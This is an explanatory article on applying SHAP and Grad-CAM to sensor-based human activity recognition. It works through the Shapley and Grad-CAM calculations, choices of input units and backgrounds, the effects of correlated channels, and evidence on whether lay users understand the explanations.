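# SHAP and Grad-CAM in sensor-based activity recognition, and how well non-experts understand them

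## Activity recognition from sensors, and what a post-hoc explanation is

Human activity recognition (HAR) means working out what a person is doing from sensor data. The sensors may be in a phone or watch, on the doors and drawers of a home, or in a camera system that tracks the body's joints. Common uses are health monitoring, care of older people and fitness tracking. Most systems use machine-learning models trained on labelled recordings. Many of these models are neural networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting them why the network labelled a given stretch of data "walking".

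Explanation methods are meant to fill that gap. Two are common in this field. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs, and Grad-CAM uses gradients inside a network to show which stretches of the input supported a class. Engineers can use either to debug a model, but it is much less clear whether a carer or a patient can use the output. That depends on what the sensors measure and what counts as a good explanation.

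### From sensor to label

One example is *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository that researchers still use as a benchmark. Thirty volunteers aged 19 to 48 wore a Samsung Galaxy S II at the waist while they walked, climbed stairs, descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The phone's accelerometer recorded acceleration along three axes and its gyroscope recorded rotation about three axes, each 50 times a second. The researchers filmed the sessions and labelled the data by hand from the video.

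Each sensor axis produces one stream of readings, called a channel. A filter then splits acceleration into the slowly changing pull of gravity and the movement of the body. *Signature-Based Feature Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (Jarrar, Cresson and Paroissin, 2026) uses six channels, three for body acceleration and three for the gyroscope. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (Pebrianto, 2026) adds three for total acceleration, making nine. The choice affects any later explanation, because total acceleration includes gravity, which shows how the phone is tilted, and an explanation can attribute a prediction only to channels the model received.

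Next, software cuts the recording into windows of 2.56 seconds. A new window starts every 1.28 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap by half. At 50 readings a second, each window holds 128 readings per channel, and six channels give a grid of 6 × 128 = 768 numbers. The model classifies each grid separately. Jarrar and colleagues point out that a window this short may miss a full movement cycle, because a step can begin in one window and end in the next. The problem is far worse for long activities. Half an hour of cooking, a single activity instance, would span about 1,400 windows, and an explanation of one window would cover only 2.56 seconds of it.

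Pebrianto's simplest network passes the grid through three convolutional blocks. A convolutional layer slides a small filter along the time axis and records how closely the readings at each position match the filter's pattern, such as a sharp jolt followed by a dip. The resulting row of numbers, called a feature map, stays in time order, and Grad-CAM needs that order to project its scores back onto the window. A recurrent network instead takes the readings one time step after another and updates a running summary. The usual version is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Many activity recognition models put an LSTM after convolutional layers. SHAP in its general form needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it applies to all of these models.

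The last layer produces one raw score $z$ for each activity, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $c$ is the activity being scored, and the sum runs over all six activities. For one window, the model might output 0.81 for climbing stairs, 0.15 for level walking and 0.04 for the other four combined, and the system reports the activity with the highest value. An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one of these outputs. The readings that favour "climbing stairs" may differ from those that count against "walking".

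These models make mistakes. Pebrianto tested them only on people absent from the training data and measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each activity and averages those scores. Four neural networks scored 0.932 to 0.936 on the UCI data, and four classical models scored 0.910 to 0.929. The classical models received 17 summary statistics per channel, such as the dominant frequency, so an explanation of one of them would rank statistics rather than moments in time. On KU-HAR, a dataset with 18 activities, the best network scored 0.828, below a tree-based model's 0.857. Looser tests inflate the scores. When windows from the same person could fall in both the training and test sets, one network's score rose by 0.033 on the UCI data and 0.093 on KU-HAR.

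The errors are also concentrated in certain activities. The best network on the UCI data recognised only about 82 per cent of standing windows and often confused standing with sitting, probably because a phone at the waist hardly moves in either posture. Users will therefore see wrong labels, and an explanation has to be of some use to them in those cases.

### Why the kind of sensor matters

The phone in this example produces inertial data, but smart homes produce a quite different kind. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) represents a household recording as a sequence of events, each with a sensor, a value and a time. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) also joins the start and end of each condition into a readable state, such as the medicine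 drawer being open from 10:18 to 10:19, or someone being on the couch from 7:45 to 9:12 in the evening.

Another type of data is skeleton data, the coordinates of body joints over successive video frames. *Choose Your Explanation* (2024) compares SHAP and Grad-CAM on skeleton data, including recordings of infants with cerebral palsy, and shows the scores on a figure of the body by highlighting joints such as the knees or shoulders.

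*X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) argues that an average user can read an image or a text but not motion-sensor data, so highlighting a segment of that data does little to help the user understand the decision. Someone who knows what an open medicine drawer is, for example, is unlikely to know what it means for the y-axis of a gyroscope to swing between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds. Skeleton data fall somewhere in between. Users know what a knee is, but a high score on the knee doesn't show which movement of it counted.

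The type of sensor data limits how far findings generalise. Das and colleagues and Fiori and colleagues both asked lay people about explanations of household events, written as sentences. If people respond well to those explanations, the reason may be as much that events such as a drawer opening are familiar as that the attribution method is good. Fiori and colleagues also convert any inertial data into states such as "sitting" before the explanation stage, so their readers never see an acceleration trace. These studies therefore don't show that a heat map over raw acceleration, with attribution scores as colours, would work for the same people, and if it failed, that wouldn't count against SHAP in a smart home.

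The raw output of the methods that Das and colleagues tried on household data is a list of sensor identifiers, such as M026, M017 and T002, which someone still has to translate. They can do this by looking up where each sensor is installed, but no equivalent list exists for the fluctuations in a gyroscope signal.

### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's prediction without changing the model. In Fiori and colleagues' formal definition, a classifier $h$ takes a window $w$ and returns an activity, $h(w)$. An explanation method assigns each event in $w$ a value for its importance to that prediction. The explanation $e(h(w))$ is the set of most important events, for instance those with values above a threshold.

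Under this definition, a post-hoc explanation is made in two steps. SHAP or Grad-CAM computes the scores, then a designer chooses the threshold and whether to show the result as a heat map, a bar chart or a sentence. When a non-expert misreads an explanation, either step could be the cause, and it is hard to tell which from a study that tests only one finished display.

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model whose workings people can follow. Samdani, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and explainable artificial intelligence for wearable sensor-based fall risk assessment*, count decision trees and logistic regression as interpretable because a reader can trace the decision through the model's structure. Jeyakumar and colleagues built a more elaborate example, X-CHAR, which turns sensor data into a sequence of named steps and then classifies the sequence. For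 hygienic use of a restroom, the steps are entering, using the toilet, flushing, washing hands and leaving. If handwashing is missing, the model can flag the visit as unhygienic, with the missing step as the explanation.

Jeyakumar and colleagues argue that post-hoc heat maps show which regions mattered but leave out the rest of the reasoning. Samdani and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no consistent loss of accuracy from using interpretable models, which scored between 0.65 and 0.92. This is weak evidence for activity recognition, because the studies assessed the risk of falling, defined that risk in different ways and never tested a model on outside data.

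Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input. Some researchers treated it as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on it. A model with named steps should be checked in the same way. Post-hoc methods also have a large practical advantage because they work on existing models. Kundu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their review *Explainable Human Activity Recognition*, report that post-hoc methods dominate the field for roughly this reason.

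Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction. Das and colleagues illustrate it with a person whose lights go off during a television programme and who asks, "why did you think I was sleeping?" A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by ranking the sensors it depends on most. Grad-CAM and SHAP both give local explanations, but analysts often average SHAP scores over many windows to get a global ranking. Accelerometer channels may matter most across a dataset even when the gyroscope determines the prediction for one window, so the person whose lights went off needs a local explanation.

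### Who wants an explanation, and of what

Developers want explanations that help them find faults. Kundu and colleagues describe how attribution scores help developers diagnose misclassifications, detect spurious correlations and decide which sensors to keep. Global rankings are useful for much of this work, and developers know what a sensor channel is.

Clinicians usually want to know about one patient. Samdani and colleagues write that in fall-risk assessment, the clinician needs to understand which sensor-derived features drive an individual's risk estimate, and why, to plan rehabilitation or make a referral. This calls for a local explanation, which covers a single prediction, but only two of their 11 studies offered local explanations alongside global ones, which describe the model's overall behavior.

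Caregivers may have no clinical or technical training. Das and colleagues describe a remote caregiver who monitors an older adult living alone. If the system labels the adult's activity "sleeping" at two in the afternoon, the caregiver wants to know whether to believe it, and perhaps whether to call.

The people being monitored get the least attention. *What should AI explain to you* (van Leersum, 2026) reports on interviews with 28 people aged 66 to 86 in the Netherlands. Their views ranged from seeing explanations as undesirable to seeing them as necessary, and most favoured some form of joint decision-making between people and machines. One woman had turned down an offer of intelligent sensors for her home. The interviews dealt with AI in general, so they cannot settle what an activity recognition system should display, but they are evidence against assuming that everyone wants more explanation.

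"Non-expert" covers a wide range of people. A physiotherapist and a patient's daughter may both lack machine-learning training, but the physiotherapist knows what an abnormal gait looks like and may learn more than the daughter from an explanation that highlights the knee.

### Four standards for a good explanation

People who call an explanation "good" can mean at least four things. The table applies each meaning to the same heat map, for one window that the model labelled "climbing stairs".

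| Standard | Question about the heat map | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did the model actually rely on the highlighted readings? | Alter those readings and measure the change in the output |
| Plausibility | Do the highlighted readings fit what people believe about climbing stairs? | Compare the map with human annotations or judgements |
| Preference | Do people like this display, or choose it over another? | Ratings and side-by-side choices |
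| Comprehension | What can people correctly infer or do after seeing it? | Ask them to predict the model's output or catch its errors |

Suppose the heat map highlights the jolt of each footfall. The map is plausible because it looks right to a person, but it is unfaithful if the model actually relied on the tilt of the phone, and looking at the map can't reveal this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness and plausibility should be kept separate, and that human judgement therefore should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

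Improving one of these properties does not necessarily improve the other. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that gave away the class. Some of their training methods raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut improved by at most 1.6 points, and the more plausible explanations were not reliably more faithful. Because these were image models, the numbers can't be applied to accelerometer data, but it seems likely that one property can improve without the other there too.

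Users can also understand an explanation that is not faithful to the system's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

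Preference is the easiest of the four to measure and the easiest to mistake for comprehension. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave 189 people a task about when to claim a pension, with useful explanations, empty ones or none. The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the software agent, but those with useful explanations made smaller errors on a later test than those with empty ones. Compared with people who had no explanation, those with useful explanations earned significantly more bonus pay, but their errors were not significantly smaller.

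A study can measure both how well people understand a model and how they rate its explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compares how accurately people predict a model's output before and after they see explanations, and collects their ratings of those explanations separately. Felt understanding, or how well people think they understand the model, belongs with the ratings. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes it from tested understanding and cites evidence that people become less confident that they understand a model once they have to apply that understanding.

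## How SHAP is computed for a window of sensor data

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains one output of the model for one window, such as the probability of "walking". Software runs the model many times with different parts of the window missing and records how the output changes. It then divides the prediction among the parts using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this rule into a general method for machine-learning models, in which the model's inputs are the team members and its output is the winnings.

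### The Shapley value

Let $N$ be the set of inputs that will receive scores and $d$ the number of inputs in it. The score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in the group. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, so the square brackets give the change in the output when $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the weight given to that change. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1.

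*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the weight as a probability. If the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The score is therefore the average change in the output when $i$ arrives, over every possible order.

As an example, take a model that receives data from an ankle accelerometer (A), a wrist accelerometer (W) and a gyroscope (G). For one window, the probability of "walking" is 0.20 with no sensor data and 0.80 with all three sensors. With one sensor it is 0.60 for A, 0.30 for W and 0.50 for G. With two it is 0.70 for A and W, 0.70 for A and G, and 0.55 for W and G. The three sensors can arrive in six orders:

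| Order of arrival | A adds | W adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, W, G | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, G, W | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| W, A, G | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| W, G, A | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| G, A, W | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| G, W, A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

The averages are the SHAP values. Apart from rounding, they sum to 0.60, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.80. The formula gives the same result with fewer terms, because orders that put the same sensors ahead of A share a term:

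$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.25) = 0.317$$

The ankle accelerometer raises the probability by 0.40 on its own, but its score is 0.317 because its data overlap with the gyroscope's. Both sensors respond to the rhythm of the steps, so the ankle data add only 0.20 or 0.25 when the gyroscope data are already present.

A chart of the three scores doesn't show this overlap. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, proposed interaction values that measure it separately. In the example, the interaction between A and G is −0.175, which means that together they add 0.175 less than the sum of their separate effects, averaged over the cases with and without wrist data. Someone who sees only the score of 0.317 can't tell whether the ankle sensor had a moderate effect of its own or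 a strong effect that it shared with another sensor.

### Three guarantees

Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given definition of $v(S)$, only one set of additive scores has three properties. The first, local accuracy, means that the starting value plus all the scores equals the model's output. In the example, 0.20 plus the three scores gives 0.80.

Missingness means that an input absent from the window, such as a gyroscope that was switched off, gets a score of zero.

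Consistency means that if a retrained model gains at least as much from the wrist sensor as before, whichever other sensors are present, the wrist sensor's score can't fall. Lundberg and colleagues showed that several popular importance measures for decision trees violate consistency. In their example, two small trees predict the risk of illness from fever and cough. Cough has a larger effect in the second tree, yet the older measures scored it lower there.

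Some evidence suggests that people without technical training find this way of dividing credit natural. Lundberg and colleagues told 34 online participants that a patient's risk rose from 20 to 80 when fever and cough were both present, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. But dividing credit between two familiar symptoms, with the whole decision tree in view, is much easier than interpreting scores for six axes of motion.

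Even with the three guarantees, whoever sets up the explanation must still decide which inputs get scores and what it means for an input to be absent. Different choices can produce very different heat maps for the same window and model.

### Choosing what to score

The window described earlier, with 6 channels of 128 readings, can be divided in several ways.

| Unit | Number of units | Question |
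|---|---|---|
| Hand-made feature | Depends on the features chosen | Which summary of the movement mattered, such as its dominant frequency? |
| Single reading | 768 | Which channel mattered at which instant? |
| Segment of 16 readings across all channels | 8 | Which third of a second mattered? |
| Channel | 6 | Which axis of which sensor mattered? |
| Whole sensor | 2 | How much did the accelerometer and the gyroscope each matter? |

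When a model takes summary statistics as input, SHAP usually scores each of these hand-made features. Kundu and colleagues describe work on the UCI smartphone data that scored time- and frequency-domain features in a model built from decision trees. An engineer can use such scores to decide which statistics to keep, but one sensor's contribution may be split across many features. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) make this criticism of industrial monitoring systems that score features such as kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed a signal is, without computing a total for the sensor.

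Scoring each reading separately gives the most detailed map. *TRACE-TS* (2026) merges SHAP with Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, and displays the scores for wearable data as a grid with one row per channel and one column per time step. In its grid for jogging, bright patches repeat along the wrist-acceleration row in time with the stride.

Nobody can compute the exact Shapley values for such a grid. The formula requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Three sensors have 8 combinations, six channels have 64, and 20 inputs have about a million. Sarpong and Commey treat 20 inputs as roughly the practical limit, but 768 readings have $2^{768}$ combinations, or about $10^{231}$. Even exact scores would be awkward to use, because a rise of 0.60 shared among 768 readings averages less than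 0.001 each, and removing one reading changes very little when its neighbours are only a fiftieth of a second away.

Scoring segments of time reduces the number of units and gives each one enough data to matter, but someone has to decide where to put the boundaries. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of placing them, on five datasets and with four kinds of classifier. One dataset held three-axis accelerometer recordings of hand gestures, and another the positions of body joints during a weightlifting exercise. The number of segments affected explanation quality more than the method of placing them, and equal-length segments usually did as well as or better than more elaborate alternatives. This suggests that a designer can pick a simple length that suits the display,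 at least for short recordings like these, though some combinations of data and model were exceptions.

Papadeas and colleagues also corrected a common mistake in turning segment scores into a heat map. If a segment of 16 readings scores 0.24 and the software gives each reading the full 0.24, the readings add up to 3.84, and long segments look far more important than they are. Dividing the score by the segment's length gives each reading 0.015 and keeps the total at 0.24. The correction made the biggest difference where segments varied widely in length. The colours still don't show which readings within a segment mattered, because each reading gets an equal share of the score.

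SHAP values can be calculated exactly for channels or whole sensors because there are few of them. These values help with hardware decisions, such as whether a system needs a gyroscope, but they don't show which parts of the window mattered. Dividing each of the six channels into eight segments provides both kinds of information, but it creates 48 units and about 280 trillion combinations, which again requires approximation.

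Two procedures can produce a score for a whole sensor. One computes a score for each reading or channel and then adds these scores up. The other treats the sensor as one player, so that all its readings are present or absent together. The results can differ. In the worked example, the separate scores of the two accelerometers, A and W, add up to 0.408. If A and W form one player, its score is 0.40, the average of 0.50 (when it is added first) and 0.30 (when it is added after the gyroscope).

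The gap is small in this case, but it can grow when readings matter mainly in combination. Franco de la Peña and colleagues favour grouping readings first because adding up their SHAP values afterwards can miss dependencies over time. They found that grouping first located faults more precisely than standard SHAP on data from a water-treatment plant. Their argument also applies to human movement, because a step consists of many readings in sequence, but a failed valve is easier to confirm as the cause of a fault than any "true" cause of a walking prediction.

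### Kernel, Tree and Deep SHAP

Most software approximates the formula or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. The software draws patterns of present and absent inputs, builds a window for each pattern and runs the model on it. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each input, and the regression coefficients are the scores. Each pattern $z$, with $|z|$ of its $d$ inputs present, has the weight

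$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $\binom{d}{|z|}$ is the number of patterns of that size. With six channels, a pattern with one or five channels present has a weight of 1/6, and a pattern with three present has a weight of 1/36. Nearly empty and nearly complete windows count most because they show most directly what a single channel adds. The completely empty and completely full windows act as fixed constraints, which keeps the sum of the scores correct.

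If every pattern is included, the regression reproduces the Shapley values exactly. With 768 readings, the software can try only a tiny fraction of the patterns, so the scores contain sampling error, and two runs on the same window can produce different maps. Another approach draws random arrival orders and averages the changes, as in the six-row table above. Sarpong and Commey note that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

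Tree SHAP applies only to models built from decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost. Lundberg and colleagues' method follows all the feature combinations down a tree at once, recording what proportion of the combinations of each size reaches each leaf. It gives exact values for its chosen definition of an absent feature, and the computing time no longer doubles with every added feature. Explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds. In activity recognition, the tree models that allow this speed usually take hand-made features as input.

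Even exact Tree SHAP values depend on which version of the algorithm is used. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) distinguishes two. The path-dependent version fills in absent features using the proportions of training examples that went down each branch, so its scores depend on how the trees are built. The interventional version uses a separate set of background examples, and its scores depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. The two versions can disagree for correlated features, even though neither has approximation error.

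Deep SHAP compares a neural network's internal activity for the real window with its activity for a reference input, then passes credit for the difference backwards from the output, layer by layer. This avoids thousands of separate model runs. Deep SHAP treats the inputs as independent and replaces the non-linear parts of the network with linear approximations. Sarpong and Commey regard it as a heuristic for more complex architectures. Caution is therefore sensible with networks that contain an LSTM, because an LSTM multiplies internal signals together.

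### Variants designed for time series

Kernel SHAP does not use the order of the readings. Shuffling the columns of the grid before computing the scores and unshuffling them afterwards would change the scores only by sampling error. Several newer variants use information about time to define the units.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) treats each block of related channels over a stretch of time as one player. The method first groups the channels by how strongly each pair is related across the training data, including non-linear dependence. For each group, it then cuts the window where it detects a change in the signal's statistical behaviour. It estimates each block's SHAP value by adding the blocks in random orders. On average, this gave 96.9 per cent fewer players than treating every reading as a player.

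Kim and Park tested GroupSegment-SHAP on the UCI smartphone data with nine channels and an LSTM-based model. They masked readings in order of importance and scored each method by how much the model's predictions worsened. GroupSegment-SHAP scored 3.955, compared with 3.453 for the best of five other SHAP methods and 0.523 for Kernel SHAP. All the methods were allowed a similar number of model runs, so Kernel SHAP's low score probably reflects the difficulty of estimating hundreds of separate values from a small sample. The score doesn't show that Shapley values for single readings are wrong in principle.

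The groups could be a problem for a lay audience. One combined the y-axis of body acceleration with the z-axis of the gyroscope. This makes statistical sense because the two channels vary together, but the pair doesn't correspond to any single part of the phone, so a display would need some other name for it.

Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, score patterns that extend over the whole window. They point out that a trend is spread across all the readings. A map of single readings therefore gives each one a little credit and never shows that the trend mattered. C-SHAP splits a signal into components, such as its trend, its changes in amplitude and its frequency bands, and treats each component as a player. If the model being explained receives the raw signal, the components must combine to reproduce that signal exactly. Otherwise, the window with every component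 present would differ from the one the model classified.

Jutte and colleagues applied this to data from an accelerometer at the knee, aiming to produce an explanation that domain experts or lay users could understand. "Trend" on its own is still a signal-processing term, but this slow component of the signal mostly reflects tilt, so a designer might plausibly describe it as the angle of the leg.

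*ShapeX* (2025) learns short characteristic shapes during training, finds the parts of a new recording that match them, and computes Shapley values for those parts. For a repetitive activity such as walking, this could keep a whole footfall as one unit instead of splitting it at an arbitrary boundary.

Some SHAP variants rely on assumptions that fit activity data poorly. According to Jutte and colleagues, TimeSHAP saves time by merging the early part of a sequence into one unit, on the assumption that recurrent networks depend mainly on recent inputs. But in a 2.56-second window of walking, the first step may be as informative as the last.

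### What replaces an absent reading

A trained network expects all 768 numbers and can't process a window with gaps. To make a reading "absent", the software replaces it with a value from background data. In the most common version of SHAP, the output for a group of inputs $S$ is an average over $B$ background windows:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\bigl(x_S,\; x^{(b)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $x_S$ is the part kept from the real window, and $x^{(b)}_{\bar S}$ is the part taken from background window $b$. To obtain the value of 0.60 for the ankle accelerometer alone, the software would keep the real ankle readings, copy the wrist and gyroscope readings from a background window, run the model, and repeat this for the other background windows. With 100 background windows, the seven incomplete combinations in the example need 700 runs, and the complete window needs one more. *Choose Your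 Explanation* used 100 random training samples as the background for its skeleton data, and the Tree SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000.

The background also sets the starting value. The 0.20 in the example is the model's average output over the background windows, and the scores account for the difference between that and this window's 0.80. If the background contained only walking and had an average output of 0.90, the scores for the same window would sum to −0.10. A chart could then show most of the sensors counting against "walking" for a window that the model confidently labelled "walking", and a carer who didn't know about the background would be unable to understand why.

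Many implementations save time by using one artificial window instead of a sample of real ones. An all-zero window is common, but zero has a physical meaning for motion sensors: the device isn't rotating if every gyroscope channel reads zero, and it is in free fall if every total-acceleration channel does. An average window is little better for rhythmic movement, because the peaks of one person's steps fall on the troughs of another's and the result is nearly flat. The data the model receives for an "absent" sensor may therefore resemble data from someone sitting still.

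With a single reference window, a reading that equals its reference value always gets a score of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. This is awkward for still postures. If the reference were zero, a motionless gyroscope's readings would all score zero for a prediction of "sitting", even if the model relied on that stillness.

Papadeas and colleagues compared zero and average backgrounds and usually found little difference. When the two did differ, the average window mostly did better. In preliminary tests, real training examples did slightly better than both but took much more computation. These results are mildly reassuring about the background's effect on overall explanation scores, but the problem remains for individual predictions such as "sitting".

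Real background windows avoid the flat signal but create impossible movements. Replacing the wrist readings in a walking window with those from someone lying down produces data for a person who walks with a resting arm. Replacing single readings is worse because it adds isolated spikes that no limb could produce to the smooth signal of a leg swing. Some channels also depend on each other. In the nine-channel version of the UCI data, total acceleration is body acceleration plus gravity, so replacing only total or only body acceleration implies that gravity has changed.

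*Choose Your Explanation* raises a similar concern about LIME, another method that alters inputs at random, because arbitrary changes to joint coordinates easily produce unrealistic movements. The model never learned from such inputs, so its outputs for them may be erratic, yet SHAP averages those outputs into every score. Smoother replacements partly address this problem, and *ShapeX* derives them from the values at the two edges of the missing stretch. Larger units also help because they leave fewer unnatural joins.

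### Correlated channels

A more fundamental remedy is to choose replacements that are realistic given the remaining readings. If the ankle data show walking, the software fills in wrist data from people who were walking. This gives a different quantity, called the conditional Shapley value. The version described so far, which ignores the remaining readings when it picks replacements, is called interventional. The two are the same only when the inputs are independent, and readings from sensors worn on the same moving body never are.

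Suppose a model uses only the ankle accelerometer, and the wrist always moves in perfect time with the ankle. The probability of "walking" is 0.20 with no data and 0.80 with ankle data. The interventional method assigns 0.60 to the ankle and zero to the wrist. Under the conditional method, the expected output is 0.80 with either sensor, because wrist data alone are enough to infer the ankle's movement. Each sensor therefore gets 0.30, even though the model doesn't use the wrist.

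Specialists disagree about which to prefer. Sarpong and Commey describe one camp that recommends interventional values because conditional ones confuse association with causation. The other camp objects that interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur in real data. In this example, the interventional answer is better for judging faithfulness because it correctly gives an unused sensor no credit, but it may have tested the model on combinations of sensor readings that no body could produce. Sarpong and Commey want every study to state which version it computed. That advice is worth following in activity recognition, because readers can't tell what a wrist score means if they know only that a study "used SHAP".

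Interventional values can also mislead when the model does use both of two correlated channels. For example, two accelerometer channels might carry the same information, so that either one raises the probability of "walking" by 0.40 and the second adds nothing. Each then gets a SHAP value of 0.20. A gyroscope channel that independently adds 0.25 would rank first, even though the accelerometer information had a larger effect. Adding the three channels of total acceleration to a model that already receives body acceleration could split the values in this way, even if the person's movement were unchanged.

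Correlation can also make explanations unstable. Kundu and colleagues report that LIME explanations of wearable data varied from one instance to the next when features were correlated. Kim and Park tested SHAP methods by taking one sample from each of their four datasets, changing the background data ten times and comparing the resulting maps. Kernel SHAP's maps varied most, while GroupSegment-SHAP's were consistently similar. One sample per dataset is very little evidence, and larger units tend to produce steadier maps anyway because they average over more readings.

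Grouping correlated channels before the calculation prevents this split. In the example with two matching accelerometer channels, the pair treated as a single player would score 0.40 and rank above the gyroscope's 0.25. But the explanation would no longer show the direction of the movement, which a physiotherapist might want to know.

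## How Grad-CAM is computed for a window of sensor data

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) runs the model once, works backwards from one activity's score to the feature maps inside the network, and combines those maps into a heat map. It removes nothing from the window and needs no background data, so it avoids the impossible movements that SHAP can create. But it works only on networks with suitable feature maps, and it scores positions in those maps instead of the original readings.

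### From images to sensor windows

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed the method for image classifiers. In an image network, each filter in a convolutional layer produces a small grid, such as 14 × 14, that shows where in the picture the filter found its pattern. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, let $Z$ be the number of positions in the map, and let $z_c$ be the raw score for class $c$ before softmax. Each map gets one weight:

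$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The fraction on the right is the gradient, which measures how fast the class score would rise if the filter's response at that position increased slightly. The software averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight, multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together. It then sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

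In a window of sensor data, filters slide only along the time axis, so one of the two sums disappears. For feature maps with $T$ positions in time,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_t}, \qquad L_t^c = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_t\Bigr)$$

and $L_t^c$ is the heat map's value at position $t$. Aquino, Costa and Costa Filho (2022), in *Explaining One-Dimensional Convolutional Models in Human Activity Recognition and Biometric Identification Tasks*, applied a version of this to three-second accelerometer windows of 17 daily activities and falls. Another option is to draw the sensor data as an image and use image methods directly, as the smart-home system DeXAR does.

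### A worked example

Suppose a network reduces a window of 128 readings to two feature maps with four positions each, [0, 1, 3, 0] and [2, 1, 0, 0]. The gradients of the "climbing stairs" score are [0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3] for map 1 and [−0.4, −0.1, −0.3, −0.2] for map 2. Each map's weight is the average of its gradients, which is 0.5 for map 1 and −0.25 for map 2.

| | 0–0.64 s | 0.64–1.28 s | 1.28–1.92 s | 1.92–2.56 s |
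|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 × 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Map 2 × −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Heat map | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each position stands for 32 readings, or 0.64 seconds at 50 readings a second, so the peak marks roughly 1.28 to 1.92 seconds.

The software still has to spread four values over 128 readings. Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives all 32 readings in a position the same value, which produces bands with hard edges. Linear interpolation produces gradual slopes between the values. Aquino and colleagues chose bands because the smooth version made it harder to tell a very important segment from a moderately important one. The edges of a band come from the network's layout, though, so an edge at 1.28 seconds doesn't mean the movement changed then.

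The highlighted band can also be much narrower than the stretch of data used to compute it. For example, a network can reduce 128 readings to four positions with five convolutional layers that have filters three values wide, halving the length after each layer. Each final position then depends on up to 94 readings. The peak in the example would depend on data from about 0.7 to 2.5 seconds, nearly three times the length of the highlighted band.

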